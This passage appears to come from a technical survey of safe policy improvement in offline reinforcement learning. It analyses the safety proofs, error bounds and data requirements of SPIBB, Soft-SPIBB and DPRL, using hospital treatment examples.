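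The constraint does not make the search harder. In this state, the hospital in effect chooses between two mixtures of actions. Both assign probability 0.1 to a₁ and 0.2 to a₄, and the remaining 0.7 goes to a₂ in the first mixture and a₃ in the second. If we treat each mixture as a single action, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, so policy iteration finds the best policy in the restricted class. Laroche and colleagues describe the extra computation as insignificant.

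The threshold N∧ controls how far the policy can move from the baseline. With N∧ = 0, no pair is bootstrapped and SPIBB is the same as Basic RL. If N∧ exceeds every count in the dataset, SPIBB returns the baseline.

State-action pairs that never occur in the data need a convention, because P̂ is undefined for them but the baseline may still give them some probability. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) sets all transition probabilities from such a pair to zero, so the estimated process yields no further reward after it. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) instead disables the action in the estimated model.

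### Allowing rare actions to be dropped

The strict version still takes a₁ one time in ten, although a₁ has the lowest estimated value of the four actions. Laroche and colleagues give two reasons this can do harm when the baseline is already good. The baseline probably takes some actions rarely because they are bad, and others only as experiments, which the new policy would repeat indefinitely.

Their relaxed version, Π≤b-SPIBB, lets a bootstrapped action have any probability up to the baseline's. To find the best such policy, the algorithm goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest, giving each as much probability as it can. In this example, a₄ comes first and gets 0.2, its maximum. Next comes a₃, which is well observed and so gets the remaining 0.8, leaving nothing for a₂ and a₁. Compared with the strict version, this moves 0.1 from a₁ to a₃ and raises the estimated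 value from 3.0 to 3.2.

In Laroche and colleagues' benchmarks, the relaxed version performed better and remained safe. They still consider the strict version useful when a hospital will collect more data and train again, because the strict version's policy keeps trying actions that little is known about.

### The safety theorem

The strict version has a proof of safety. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy π satisfies ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π_b, P*) − ζ, where

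ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − ( ρ(π, P̂) − ρ(π_b, P̂) )

and V_max is the largest absolute value that a return can have. The square root is the distance ε from the earlier discussion of what the probability ranges over. The main text of the paper prints the logarithm outside the root, but the appendix puts it inside, as does *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) in restating the theorem. Inside is correct, since solving the Weissman inequality for the distance puts the logarithm under the root. In the running example, the misprint would make the first term of ζ about five times as large.

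The theorem places no condition on the bootstrapped pairs. Some of them may never have occurred in the record, in which case their model error could be as large as 2. An earlier guarantee for Basic RL, which Laroche and colleagues adapt from Petrik and colleagues, requires at least

N∧ = ( 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) · log( |S||A|2^|S| / δ )

observations of every single pair.

### Why errors at rare pairs do not spoil the guarantee

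Suppose a hospital treats most patients in one ward, where 60 per cent recover, and transfers one in a hundred to a second ward. It has records of 1,000 transferred patients, 20 for each of 50 conditions, and the doctors gave all transferred patients with the same condition the same treatment. With N∧ = 100, every treatment in the second ward is bootstrapped. But if 800 of the 1,000 recovered, the hospital knows the recovery rate after a transfer to within about 0.025, provided that it keeps treating transferred patients as before. It doesn't need to know much about any single condition to estimate this overall rate.

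The proof generalizes this argument. In each state s that a patient reaches, any policy the strict version allows takes each bootstrapped action with the baseline's probability. With the remaining probability β(s), which is 0.7 in the state with four actions, it makes a free choice among the well-observed actions. Between one free choice and the next, the policy behaves exactly like the baseline.

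Laroche and colleagues therefore combine each free choice with the baseline-controlled steps that follow it into a single extended action, which consists of taking a and then following the baseline's bootstrapped actions until the next free choice. This gives a semi-MDP, a decision process whose actions can last several steps. The bootstrapped pairs are no longer choices, because they occur only inside extended actions. Every policy in the restricted class corresponds to a policy in the semi-MDP with the same return, and vice versa.

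Each time action a was taken in state s, the data contain one run of the corresponding extended action, including the rewards collected, the number of steps and the state in which the next free choice arose. Every remaining choice has at least N∧ such runs, regardless of what happened during them. By the concentration inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated distribution over end states, discounted for the time taken, is within L1 distance ε of the true one for every extended action, and the estimated rewards are similarly accurate.

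The rest is the same algebra as for an ordinary MDP. One extended action can distort the value by at most εV_max through its rewards and by another εV_max through its end state. Adding up over the horizon multiplies this by at most 1/(1 − γ), so every policy in the class satisfies

|ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π, P̂)| ≤ 2εV_max/(1 − γ).

The corresponding bound for an ordinary MDP is half as large, because a single step earns at most R_max, while an extended action may earn almost an entire return. Laroche and colleagues suspect the factor of 2 is unnecessary but have not proved it.

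The baseline also belongs to the class, so the bound applies to both policies. The true improvement is therefore at least −ζ, which equals the estimated improvement minus 4εV_max/(1 − γ).

The proof treats two estimates as the same without showing that they are, although they can differ. The concentration inequality applies to the frequencies with which recorded runs ended in each state, but the algorithm evaluates policies in P̂, which builds each run from single transitions and the baseline's known probabilities. If the baseline gives a certain drug to 2 per cent of transferred patients and 3 per cent happened to receive it, the drug has a weight of 3 per cent in the recorded runs and 2 per cent in P̂. The estimate from P̂ uses more information and will usually be the better one, so the discrepancy probably affects only the constants.

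### A margin that depends on the result

In the guarantee as first defined, the hospital sets the margin ζ before the analysis. In SPIBB, the hospital sets N∧ and δ instead, and ζ can be computed only after the algorithm has finished, because it depends on the estimated improvement ρ(π, P̂) − ρ(π_b, P̂). The larger this improvement, the smaller ζ is. If the improvement exceeds 4εV_max/(1 − γ), ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees that the new policy is strictly better than the old one.

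Calculating ζ from the same data that produced the policy is valid here because the error bound holds for every policy in the class at once, however the algorithm chose among them.

A hospital that needs a fixed margin can drop the estimated improvement from the formula. Since the baseline is in the class and the algorithm finds the class's best policy in P̂, the estimated improvement cannot be negative, and ζ is never larger than its first term. Scholl and colleagues state the theorem in this form. Solving for the threshold gives

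N∧ = ( 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ),

about four times the count that Basic RL requires for the same margin. But Basic RL needs that many observations of every pair, while SPIBB needs them only where the policy is to change.

Like the other bounds based on the L1 distance, the theorem's bound is very conservative. In the running example, with N∧ = 4,990, the first term is 162 on a scale only 40 wide, so no estimated improvement could make ζ small enough to be useful. According to Wienhöft and colleagues, the threshold needed for a given margin grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

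### Which rules for rare actions keep the proof

The argument requires the recorded data to bound the error in the estimated return of every policy in the restricted class. It also requires the class to include the baseline, so that the highest estimate in the class is never below the baseline's. Two similar rules each fail one of these requirements. One of them, Π₀-SPIBB, never takes a bootstrapped action and appeared in an earlier version of the paper by Laroche and colleagues.

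| Rule for bootstrapped actions | Policy in the example | Error bounded by the data | Contains the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the baseline's probability | 0.1, 0, 0.7, 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| At most the baseline's probability | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.2 | Not by this proof | Yes |
| Never | 0, 0, 1, 0 | Yes, if every state reached has a well-observed action | No |

The hospital can accurately estimate the return of a policy that uses only well-observed actions, but that return may be lower than the baseline's. If the baseline is good because of a rarely used treatment, dropping that treatment lowers the return. The algorithm drops it even if the estimated model predicts the loss, because it can choose only among policies that use well-observed actions. Laroche and colleagues found that this variant was often unsafe.

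The relaxed version includes the baseline, but it changes the mixture of actions inside the extended actions. The recorded runs followed the baseline's mixture, so they are not samples of the new one. The algorithm also selects which rare actions to keep based on their estimates, which brings back the bias towards actions whose estimates are high by chance.

Suppose 120 of 200 patients received a standard treatment and 72 of them recovered, matching its true recovery rate of 0.6. The other 80 received one of forty alternatives, two patients to each, and every alternative has a true recovery rate of 0.7. With N∧ = 100, only the standard treatment is well observed. The strict version returns the baseline, whose true recovery rate is 0.64. The relaxed version keeps an alternative only if both of its patients recovered, which happens with probability 0.49. On average, it drops about twenty of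 the forty alternatives and moves their patients to the standard treatment, which is worse. The estimated recovery rate rises to about 0.68, while the true rate falls to about 0.62.

The example shows why the strict version's proof does not carry over to the relaxed version, which Scholl and colleagues accordingly class as a heuristic with no theoretical safety guarantee. The example does not show that the relaxed version violates the strict version's bound, because this loss is much smaller than any margin the theorem could certify with so few patients.

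The earlier version of the paper also contains a provably safe alternative that copies the baseline's value instead of its action probabilities. In the estimated model, a bootstrapped action ends the process and gives a reward equal to the average return that followed it in the data. To match this when the policy is used, the baseline must take over for the rest of the trajectory once the policy has chosen such an action. The proof also requires at least (2/ε²) · log(2|S||A|/δ) observations of each bootstrapped pair, because an average based on one or two patients could again be high by chance. This minimum lacks the term 2^|S|, so it is about a third of the ordinary threshold in the running example and less than 1 per cent of it with 2,500 states. The strict version, however, does not require rare pairs to have occurred at all.

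### What SPIBB needs from the baseline

The semi-MDP argument uses recorded runs as samples of what happens under the baseline. This is valid only if the baseline collected the data, a requirement that Laroche and colleagues mention in a footnote to the proof.

Suppose other doctors collected the record from the two wards. They also transferred 1,000 patients, but gave 998 treatment A and only two treatment B. The baseline gives B to everyone in the second ward. Both patients who received B recovered, although its true recovery rate is 0.3. With N∧ = 100, treatment B is bootstrapped, so the new policy keeps it for all transferred patients. In the estimated model, a transfer now leads to certain recovery. Because the transfer has 1,000 observations, the algorithm is free to choose it, and it transfers everyone. The recovery rate drops from about 0.6 to 0.3. If the baseline had collected the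 data, about a thousand patients would have received B, and the low rate would have been obvious.

The algorithm also uses the baseline's action probabilities, which the hospital must know or estimate. And the baseline has to vary its actions. If the baseline collected all the data and always took the same action in each state, the data contain no observations of other actions, and SPIBB can only return the baseline.

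The baseline's behaviour has to be acceptable, because the new policy repeats it wherever data are scarce. To keep the new policy out of dangerous states, Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which removes actions before the improvement begins. They use the data to compute an interval for each transition probability. For each action, they then find the highest probability of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one, assuming the least favourable transition probabilities within the intervals. An action stays available only if this probability meets a threshold. The method requires the user to label the unsafe states and to know which transitions are possible.

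### What the fast algorithm gives up

Laroche and colleagues start from a criterion that resembles robust baseline regret. They want to maximise ρ(π, P̂) subject to

ρ(π, ξ) ≥ ρ(π_b, ξ) − ζ for every model ξ in Ξ.

Robust baseline regret maximises the guaranteed improvement, whereas SPIBB's criterion maximises the estimated improvement and uses the guarantee only as a constraint, so it can accept a less certain gain if the estimate is larger. Checking the constraint exactly is NP-hard even for one policy, so SPIBB searches a class of policies that a separate proof shows to be safe. Galesloot and colleagues note that the uncertainty set appears only in the theory and that the algorithm never constructs it. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that SPIBB gives up some optimality for safety.

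The strict version of SPIBB ignores the size of an observed effect when data are scarce. Suppose 50 patients received a rare treatment and none recovered, while the standard treatment is known to cure 60 per cent. By the Weissman inequality at δ = 0.05, the rare treatment's recovery rate is at most about 0.21, so minimising robust baseline regret would rule it out. Strict SPIBB with N∧ = 100 would keep prescribing it as often as before, because 50 patients are too few to meet the threshold.

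The algorithm gives all the free probability to whichever well-observed action has the higher estimate, so it also cannot hedge between possible models by randomising, which robust baseline regret sometimes requires.

Its bound on lost improvement is also weaker. The earlier version of the paper proves that the strict policy comes within 4εV_max/(1 − γ) of the best policy in the restricted class. The theorem does not limit the gap between the best policy in that class and the best policy overall, which depends on what the class excludes. Theorem 5 of Petrik and colleagues compares their solution with the best policy overall, but its bound is very loose.

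SPIBB can, however, accept improvements that robust baseline regret rejects, so it is not simply a weaker approximation to that method. In the second ward with 50 conditions, 80 per cent of 1,000 transferred patients recovered, compared with 60 per cent in the first ward. The uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that it treats each condition separately. With 20 patients in each, it allows a recovery rate of about 0.36 in all 50 conditions at once, so the worst-case comparison rules out any increase in transfers. SPIBB relies on the pooled outcome of the 1,000 patients and transfers everyone. The estimates are very unlikely to be wrong by that much in every condition at once, but a rectangular set cannot take this into account.

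With a fixed threshold, one more good outcome can also make the algorithm drop an action. Suppose the doctors gave each of two treatments to about half of their patients. Treatment A cured 61 of 100 and treatment B cured 59 of 99. With N∧ = 100, treatment B is bootstrapped and keeps its half of the patients. If one more patient receives B and recovers, B's record improves to 60 out of 100. But B is now well observed and has the lower estimate, so the algorithm switches everybody to A.

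## Allowing deviations in proportion to uncertainty

SPIBB keeps an action's probability at its baseline value when the action has N∧ − 1 observations, but lets it change freely at N∧. One extra patient can therefore change the treatment of half the patients in a hospital, even though the uncertainty hardly changes. The hundredth observation, for example, reduces the model error by only half a per cent. The threshold also ignores the size of a change. Raising a rare dose from 1 to 2 per cent of patients risks far less than giving it to everybody, but SPIBB forbids both.

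Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget. In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

Σ_a e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s,a) bounds the estimation error at the pair and the user sets ε. (This ε is a budget, not the distance ε in SPIBB's theorem.) Their algorithm, Soft-SPIBB, may change the probability of any action, but changes to poorly observed actions use up the budget faster. Strict SPIBB is the special case in which e is infinite for bootstrapped pairs and ε/2 for all others.

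### Spending the budget in a state with three actions

One of their two error functions is

e_Q(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · log( 2|S||A| / δ ) ),

which measures the error in an action's value as a fraction of V_max. With the 100 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05 of the running example, it gives the errors in this table.

| Treatment | Observations | Error | Baseline probability | Estimated value | SPIBB, N∧ = 416 | SPIBB, N∧ = 415 | Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.1 |
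|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,660 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 415 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| C | 104 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Lowering SPIBB's threshold by one raises the share of treatment B from 20 to 95 per cent. Under Soft-SPIBB, each unit of probability moved from A to C uses 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 units of budget and adds 9 to the estimated value, a gain of 18 per unit of budget. Each unit moved from A to B uses 0.3 and adds 5, a gain of 16.7 per unit of budget. The best policy therefore uses the whole budget to move a probability of 0.2 from A to C, which raises the estimated value of the state from 2.45 to 4.25.

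Exact-Soft-SPIBB finds this solution by linear programming. The absolute values in the constraint are not linear, so it adds one variable per action that must be at least as large as the change in that action's probability in either direction. Approx-Soft-SPIBB is faster. It moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest ratio of gain to its own error. Here the ratio is 5/0.2 = 25 for B and 9/0.4 = 22.5 for C, so it chooses B. If this transfer uses the whole budget, the estimated value rises to 4.12, slightly less than the optimum.

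Both solvers alternate between this step and re-evaluating the current policy in P̂. The approximate solver could otherwise cycle between policies, so it accepts a new policy in a state only if the estimated value there does not fall. Nadjahi and colleagues found that it took about twice as long as Basic RL. The exact solver did slightly better than the approximate one on average but slightly worse in the worst runs, and they did not consider the difference worth the extra computation.

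### The original safety argument

The budget comes from an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π_b, P*) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q_b(s,a) · ( π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) ).

Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to state s, and Q_b(s,a) is the true value of taking action a once and following the baseline afterwards. Suppose the hospital has an estimate of Q_b whose error at each state-action pair is at most e_Q(s,a)V_max. Using the estimate in place of Q_b then changes the inner sum by at most εV_max in any state, because the budget limits the total change in action probabilities, weighted by e_Q, to ε.

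Suppose also that the inner sum, computed with the estimated values, is nonnegative in every state. Nadjahi and colleagues call such a policy advantageous. The visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the new policy is at most εV_max/(1 − γ) worse than the baseline. Only the baseline's values have to be accurate, and the baseline was fixed before the data were collected, so e_Q does not contain the term 2^|S|.

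Soft-SPIBB does not ensure that its policy is advantageous. From the second round onwards, it ranks actions by the values of its current policy instead of the baseline's. A second theorem therefore drops this condition and uses e_P, the L1 error with the term 2^|S|. It needs a further assumption, that some constant κ < 1/γ satisfies

Σ_{s',a'} P*(s'|s,a) π_b(a'|s') e_P(s',a') ≤ κ e_P(s,a)

at every pair. The average model error one step later may then exceed the present error by a factor of at most κ, which must be below 1.053 at γ = 0.95. Under this assumption, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus two terms. One reflects errors in how often the baseline visits each state, and the other is

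(1 + γ)εV_max / ( (1 − γ)²(1 − κγ) ).

With κ = 1 and γ = 0.95, this is 15,600εV_max, compared with 20εV_max in the first theorem.

### Two faulty steps

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, found a fault in the support for each theorem.

The first concerns the error bound e_Q, which Nadjahi and colleagues derive by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the baseline's values in the estimated model. The inequality applies to an average of independent observations, but a value computed from P̂ is a nonlinear function of many counts. Suppose a patient earns a reward of 1 for each day in a unit and stays for another day with probability 0.95. At γ = 0.95, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95), or 10.3. If half of all datasets gave an estimated probability of 0.9 and the other half 1.0, the estimate would be right on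 average, but the resulting values of 6.9 and 20 would average 13.4. Nadjahi and colleagues take a similar shortcut for the visit term in the second theorem, where they treat visit frequencies computed from P̂ as an average over the transitions recorded in one state.

Scholl and colleagues write only that they do not know how to apply Hoeffding's inequality to these values. The claimed bound might still hold, at least with a larger constant, but it has no proof.

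The second fault is in the assumption about κ. The counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads to n final states with equal probability. The N observations of that action are split among the final states, so each has about N/n observations and a model error about √n times that of the starting state. This exceeds the permitted factor whenever √n > 1/γ, so two final states are enough for any γ above 0.707. More data does not help, because both errors shrink at the same rate.

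The state with three treatments also violates the assumption if all its 2,179 patients arrived from one earlier state-action pair that always leads there. The average of the three errors, weighted by the baseline's probabilities, is 0.135, and the error at the earlier pair is 0.087, so the ratio is 1.55. (The errors in the table are e_Q, but the ratio is the same for e_P.) Any baseline that divides patients among several treatments raises the ratio in this way. When Scholl and colleagues checked the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used for their experiments, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere for any γ above 0.6.

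Neither fault shows that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe. The counterexample has only one action, so every policy equals the baseline and no algorithm can do harm. But the evidence for its safety is experimental. Nadjahi and colleagues ran Soft-SPIBB 100,000 times on random environments with 50 states and a baseline close to the optimum. Approx-Soft-SPIBB beat both versions of SPIBB on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Its mean over the worst 0.1 per cent fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was strongest and there were fewer than 20 trajectories.

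These runs used ε = 2. At γ = 0.95, even the first theorem would then allow a loss of 40V_max, although two policies can differ by at most 2V_max. The experiments also included a version that stops after one round, which Nadjahi and colleagues believed the first theorem covered. This version was no safer in practice and improved less when data were plentiful.

### Restoring the proof with recorded returns

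Scholl and colleagues repair the first theorem by changing the estimate. They take the average return that followed action a in state s in the record, written Q̂_D(s,a). If the baseline collected the data, each of these returns has an expected value of Q_b(s,a), and Hoeffding's inequality applies if they are independent. Their corrected theorem covers any policy that stays within the budget and also satisfies

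Σ_a Q̂_D(s,a) π(a|s) ≥ Σ_a Q̂_D(s,a) π_b(a|s)

in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a policy loses at most εG_max/(1 − γ) against the baseline. G_max is the largest absolute return of a single trajectory, which can be larger than any expected return.

The returns must be independent, but a patient who receives the same dose on Monday and Tuesday contributes two returns that share almost all their rewards. The hospital can avoid this by using only the return from each patient's first visit to a state-action pair, in which case N(s,a) must count patients instead of days. The number of patients who visit a pair is random, but this causes no difficulty because whether a patient visits it does not depend on what happens to them afterwards.

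Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB adds this advantage constraint to Approx-Soft-SPIBB. It still ranks actions by the current policy's values in P̂, and keeps a second running total to check that the recorded returns support the change. The one-round version of Soft-SPIBB does not qualify because it compares values in P̂, but it would if it used averages of recorded returns instead.

A meaningful guarantee permits only very small changes. In the running example, G_max is 20 and the permitted loss is 400ε. The table's budget of 0.1 therefore allows a loss of 40, which is no restriction. To limit the loss to 2, the hospital must set ε = 0.005, which lets it move 1 per cent of patients from treatment A to treatment C. A tighter error function would let it move more patients. The proof works with any valid bound on the error in the recorded averages, and Scholl and colleagues also derive one from Maurer and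 Pontil's inequality.

Their other new algorithm, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, is a heuristic with no proof. It charges the budget only for increases in probability:

Σ_a e(s,a) · max( 0, π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) ) ≤ ε.

In the state with three treatments, taking patients away from A now uses none of the budget, so a budget of 0.1 is enough to move 0.5 from A to B, which raises the estimated value to 4.95. The rule resembles the relaxed version of SPIBB and, like it, can drop a good treatment because of a few unlucky results. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB nevertheless performed best of the SPIBB family in Scholl and colleagues' benchmarks.

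### Acting only at decision points

All these algorithms need the baseline's action probabilities, which a hospital may be unable to write down. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that doesn't need them, called DPRL (decision points reinforcement learning). DPRL allows an action in a state if the action has at least N∧ observations there and its average recorded return is no lower than the state's average. A state with at least one allowed action is a decision point. In all other states, the algorithm defers to the doctors, who decide as before.

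DPRL uses extended actions, as the safety proof for strict SPIBB does. In DPRL, each extended action runs from one decision point to the next. DPRL estimates the rewards and transitions of these actions from the data, and uses policy iteration to choose one allowed action at each decision point.

DPRL brings back a hard threshold, and its policy can make larger jumps than SPIBB's. In the state with three treatments, the average recorded return is about 2.4. With N∧ = 416, only treatment A has enough observations, but its value is below that average, so the algorithm defers. It gives everyone treatment B with N∧ = 200 and can give everyone treatment C with N∧ = 100.

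The theorem assumes that the behaviour policy generated the trajectories and still makes the decisions wherever the algorithm defers. With rewards that are never negative, the new policy's shortfall is at most

(V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (1/N∧) · log( C(N∧)/δ ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C(N∧) is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ observations. The proof uses the same formula as the first theorem for Soft-SPIBB. States where the algorithm defers contribute nothing to the difference, and at decision points the chosen action has an estimated advantage of at least zero. Sharma and colleagues emphasise that the bound does not grow with the number of states that the data barely cover.

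In the running example, shifting the rewards to make them nonnegative gives V_max = 40. With 4,990 observations of every pair, the bound is 31, compared with 162 for the first term of SPIBB's margin. But the proof averages one return per trajectory, so the 4,990 observations of each pair must come from different patients.

The printed proof also has two gaps. It applies the union bound only to the pairs that pass the threshold, although the same data determine which pairs pass. It also treats the average return in a state as independent of how many patients received each action. Bounding the two averages separately, for all pairs and all states, closes both gaps and raises the bound in the example to at most 45. The logarithm then includes the total number of pairs, which has little effect. The last line of the proof has 1/(2N∧), but the earlier steps support only 1/N∧, which is what the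 theorem states.

For continuous states, a second version averages the returns of recorded patients within a distance r of the current one. It plans only one change and assumes that treatment follows the behaviour policy afterwards. If values differ by at most ε_r between neighbours, the theorem adds 3ε_r to the possible loss. That error can recur at every decision, so the term should apparently be 3ε_r/(1 − γ), which is twenty times as large at γ = 0.95.

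Sharma and colleagues compared DPRL with SPIBB and with two methods that penalise uncertain or unusual actions. In one toy problem, the best first action leads to many rarely visited states with good outcomes. PQI, which is pessimistic about such states, often failed to choose this action even with fairly large datasets. DPRL can identify the action as the best because it averages all the returns observed after that action.

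In a simulation on a ten-by-ten grid, an expert acts optimally except in a few states, where he usually picks the worst action. Over 500 datasets, DPRL matched the other methods on average and did better in the worst runs. SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to estimate the baseline from data. This setting suits DPRL because the expert's mistakes are frequent and confined to a few states.

DPRL also performed well on five Atari games with 100,000 recorded samples each. The description of the data is inconsistent, because the expert takes the worst action half the time in the main text but follows a partly trained policy half the time in the appendix.

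The last test used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The actions were 16 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The algorithm learned from 500 patients, with N∧ = 50, and deferred more than 95 per cent of the time. It was the only method whose estimated value exceeded that of the doctors' own decisions, but the estimate came from recorded data, and nobody treated patients with the new policy. The algorithm made so few recommendations of its own that a doctor could review each one, which is a practical advantage whether or not the theorem applies.

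The theorem offers little support at these settings. With N∧ = 50 and δ = 0.05, the bound for discrete states exceeds the whole range of returns for any γ above about 0.76, even with a single decision point. On the grid, the best threshold was only 20.

### What each constraint gives up

| Method | Valid proof of safety | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-SPIBB | None | Large changes at uncertain pairs |
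| Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Yes, with independent returns | Also changes that recorded returns do not support |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | None | Large increases at uncertain pairs |
| DPRL, discrete states | Yes, with the repaired bound | All changes outside decision points, and actions with below-average returns |
| DPRL, continuous states | Only a sketch, with an error term that seems too small | The same, and planning several changes together |

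The two methods with a valid proof both judge an action by the outcomes seen when the baseline policy made all the later decisions. They can therefore miss improvements that require two changes at once. Suppose 60 per cent of patients recover if they stay in the first ward, and 50 per cent recover if doctors transfer them to a second ward, where most receive an old drug. The data also include many transferred patients who received a new drug, and 80 per cent of them recovered. The best policy is to transfer everyone and give them the new drug.

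Both methods can adopt the new drug, but neither can increase transfers, because the recorded recovery rate after a transfer is still 50 per cent. Strict SPIBB can make both changes if every relevant pair passes its threshold. Its proof covers every combination of permitted changes, but this adds the term 2^|S| to its bound. With the other two methods, the hospital would have to introduce the new drug and collect new records before the data supported more transfers.

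## How much data the guarantees require, and how to require less

The SPIBB theorem becomes concrete once we put numbers into it. Take a problem with 25 states and 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, in which no return exceeds 1 in absolute value. That is more favourable than the running example, where returns could reach 20. The hospital wants a margin of ζ = 0.1 and takes no credit for the estimated improvement, which it cannot know in advance. The required threshold is then

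N∧ = ( 32 / (0.1² × 0.05²) ) · log( 2 × 25 × 4 × 2^25 / 0.05 ) = 1,280,000 × 25.6 ≈ 33 million.

The guarantee requires 33 million observations of each state-action pair that the new policy may change. If doctors give a dose to one in a hundred patients in a given condition, the hospital needs records of 3.3 billion such patients before the new policy can give the dose more often.

Laroche and colleagues treat N∧ as a setting to be tuned, and on their 25-state grid they used values such as 20. Solved for the margin, the formula gives

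ζ = (4/0.05) · √( (2/20) × 25.6 ) = 80 × 1.6 = 128.

Two returns between −1 and 1 cannot differ by more than 2, so any policy satisfies a guarantee with a margin of 128. The margin drops below 2 only after about 82,000 observations.

### Where the 33 million comes from

The count is a product of four numbers. The margin contributes 1/ζ² = 100, because the number of samples needed typically grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The horizon contributes 1/(1 − γ)² = 400, because the proof allows for an error of the same size and sign at each of the 20 effective steps. At γ = 0.99, the horizon factor would be 10,000 and the count about 820 million.

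The constant 32 is 2 × 4². The 2 comes from the Weissman inequality, and the 4 appears because the proof bounds two kinds of error for each of two policies. If Laroche and colleagues are right that one factor of 2 in their bound is unnecessary, the count falls to about 8 million.

The term 2^|S| contributes 17.3 of the logarithm's 25.6. Without that term, the hospital would need 10.6 million observations instead of 33 million. In a small problem, the horizon therefore matters more than the number of states. With 2,500 states, however, the logarithm is 1,746 and the hospital would need 2.2 billion observations.

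### Splitting each transition into binary choices

Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the term 2^|S| by replacing each transition with a chain of steps that have two possible outcomes each, so that no state-action pair has more than two successors.

Suppose a treatment leaves patients cured, better, unchanged or worse with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first transition leads to cured with probability 0.4 and to an auxiliary state, "not cured", with probability 0.6. From there, the patient gets better with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and otherwise moves to a second auxiliary state, "not cured and not better". The last transition leads to unchanged with probability 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 and to worse with probability 1/3. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives back the original ones. For example, the probability of getting worse is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.1.

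Each auxiliary state has only one action, no reward and no discounting, so a policy for the original problem also works in the transformed one and has the same return there.

The chain also preserves every policy's estimated return. Suppose 100 recorded patients divide into 40, 30, 20 and 10. In the chain, 60 of the 100 go to "not cured", 30 of those 60 go to the second auxiliary state, and 10 of those 30 get worse. Multiplying the estimated probabilities along the chain gives the recorded frequencies, so the estimated returns don't change. The hospital runs SPIBB as before, since the chain is used only in the proof.

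With two successors, 2^|S| becomes 2² = 4. In exchange, the number of states can grow to |S|²|A|, which enters the union bound. The new threshold is

N∧ = ( 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) · log( 8|S|²|A|² / δ ).

In the 25-state problem, the logarithm falls from 25.6 to 14.3 and the count from 33 million to 18 million. With 2,500 states, the count falls from 2.2 billion to 30 million, because it now grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Shorter chains with more outcomes at each choice would not lower the threshold further. It stays the same with three successors and rises with four or more.

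### A sharper bound for two outcomes

A choice with two outcomes has only one unknown probability, p. Wienhöft and colleagues give p a uniform prior, so that its posterior is a beta distribution, and look for the narrowest interval that contains p with sufficient posterior probability. The interval is widest when both outcomes are equally frequent, and they use that width everywhere. The resulting margin is

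ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · ( 1 − 2I⁻¹(N∧/2 + 1, N∧/2 + 1) ) − ( ρ(π, P̂) − ρ(π_b, P̂) ),

where I⁻¹ is the quantile of the beta distribution at level δ/(2|S|²|A|²). The paper's theorem omits the 2 in front of I⁻¹, although the lemma behind it and the paper's summary of its bounds include it. Without the 2, the first term could never fall below 40 in our example, however much data the hospital had.

This formula reduces the 25-state count to about 13 million. Because it relies on a prior, its guarantee is Bayesian, unlike the original theorem's.

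Wienhöft and colleagues report that the reduction already reaches a factor of ten at around a hundred states, but their own formulas give a smaller reduction. With their settings, which differ from ours only in using δ = 0.1, a hundred states require 100 million observations under the original theorem, 21 million with two successors and 16 million with the beta distribution. The two-successor formula reaches a factor of ten at about 250 states. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that more than 10 million observations per pair is infeasible in practice.

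### A gap in the two-successor proof

SPIBB's safety proof counts recorded runs of extended actions, each of which lasts until the policy next has a free choice. The auxiliary states offer no choice, so Wienhöft and colleagues class their single action as bootstrapped. An extended action therefore passes through the whole chain and ends in one of the original states. It can have as many outcomes as before the transformation, but the proof applies the bound for two outcomes to it.

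The difference is large when there are many successors. With 2,500 equally likely successors, the L1 distance between recorded and true frequencies is typically about six times the two-outcome bound, and collecting more data does not change this ratio. Stopping the extended action inside the chain would not repair the proof, because the later links have fewer observations than the first (only 30 out of 100 in the example) and their errors add up without any discount.

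The new threshold may nevertheless be about right. A large L1 distance does harm only if the values of the next states happen to correlate with the errors. For a policy that is optimal in the estimated model, Agarwal and colleagues rule this out by stopping the process at one state, and their argument also avoids a logarithm proportional to |S|. Extending their argument to SPIBB's extended actions would require a new proof.

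### What the experiments on two successors measured

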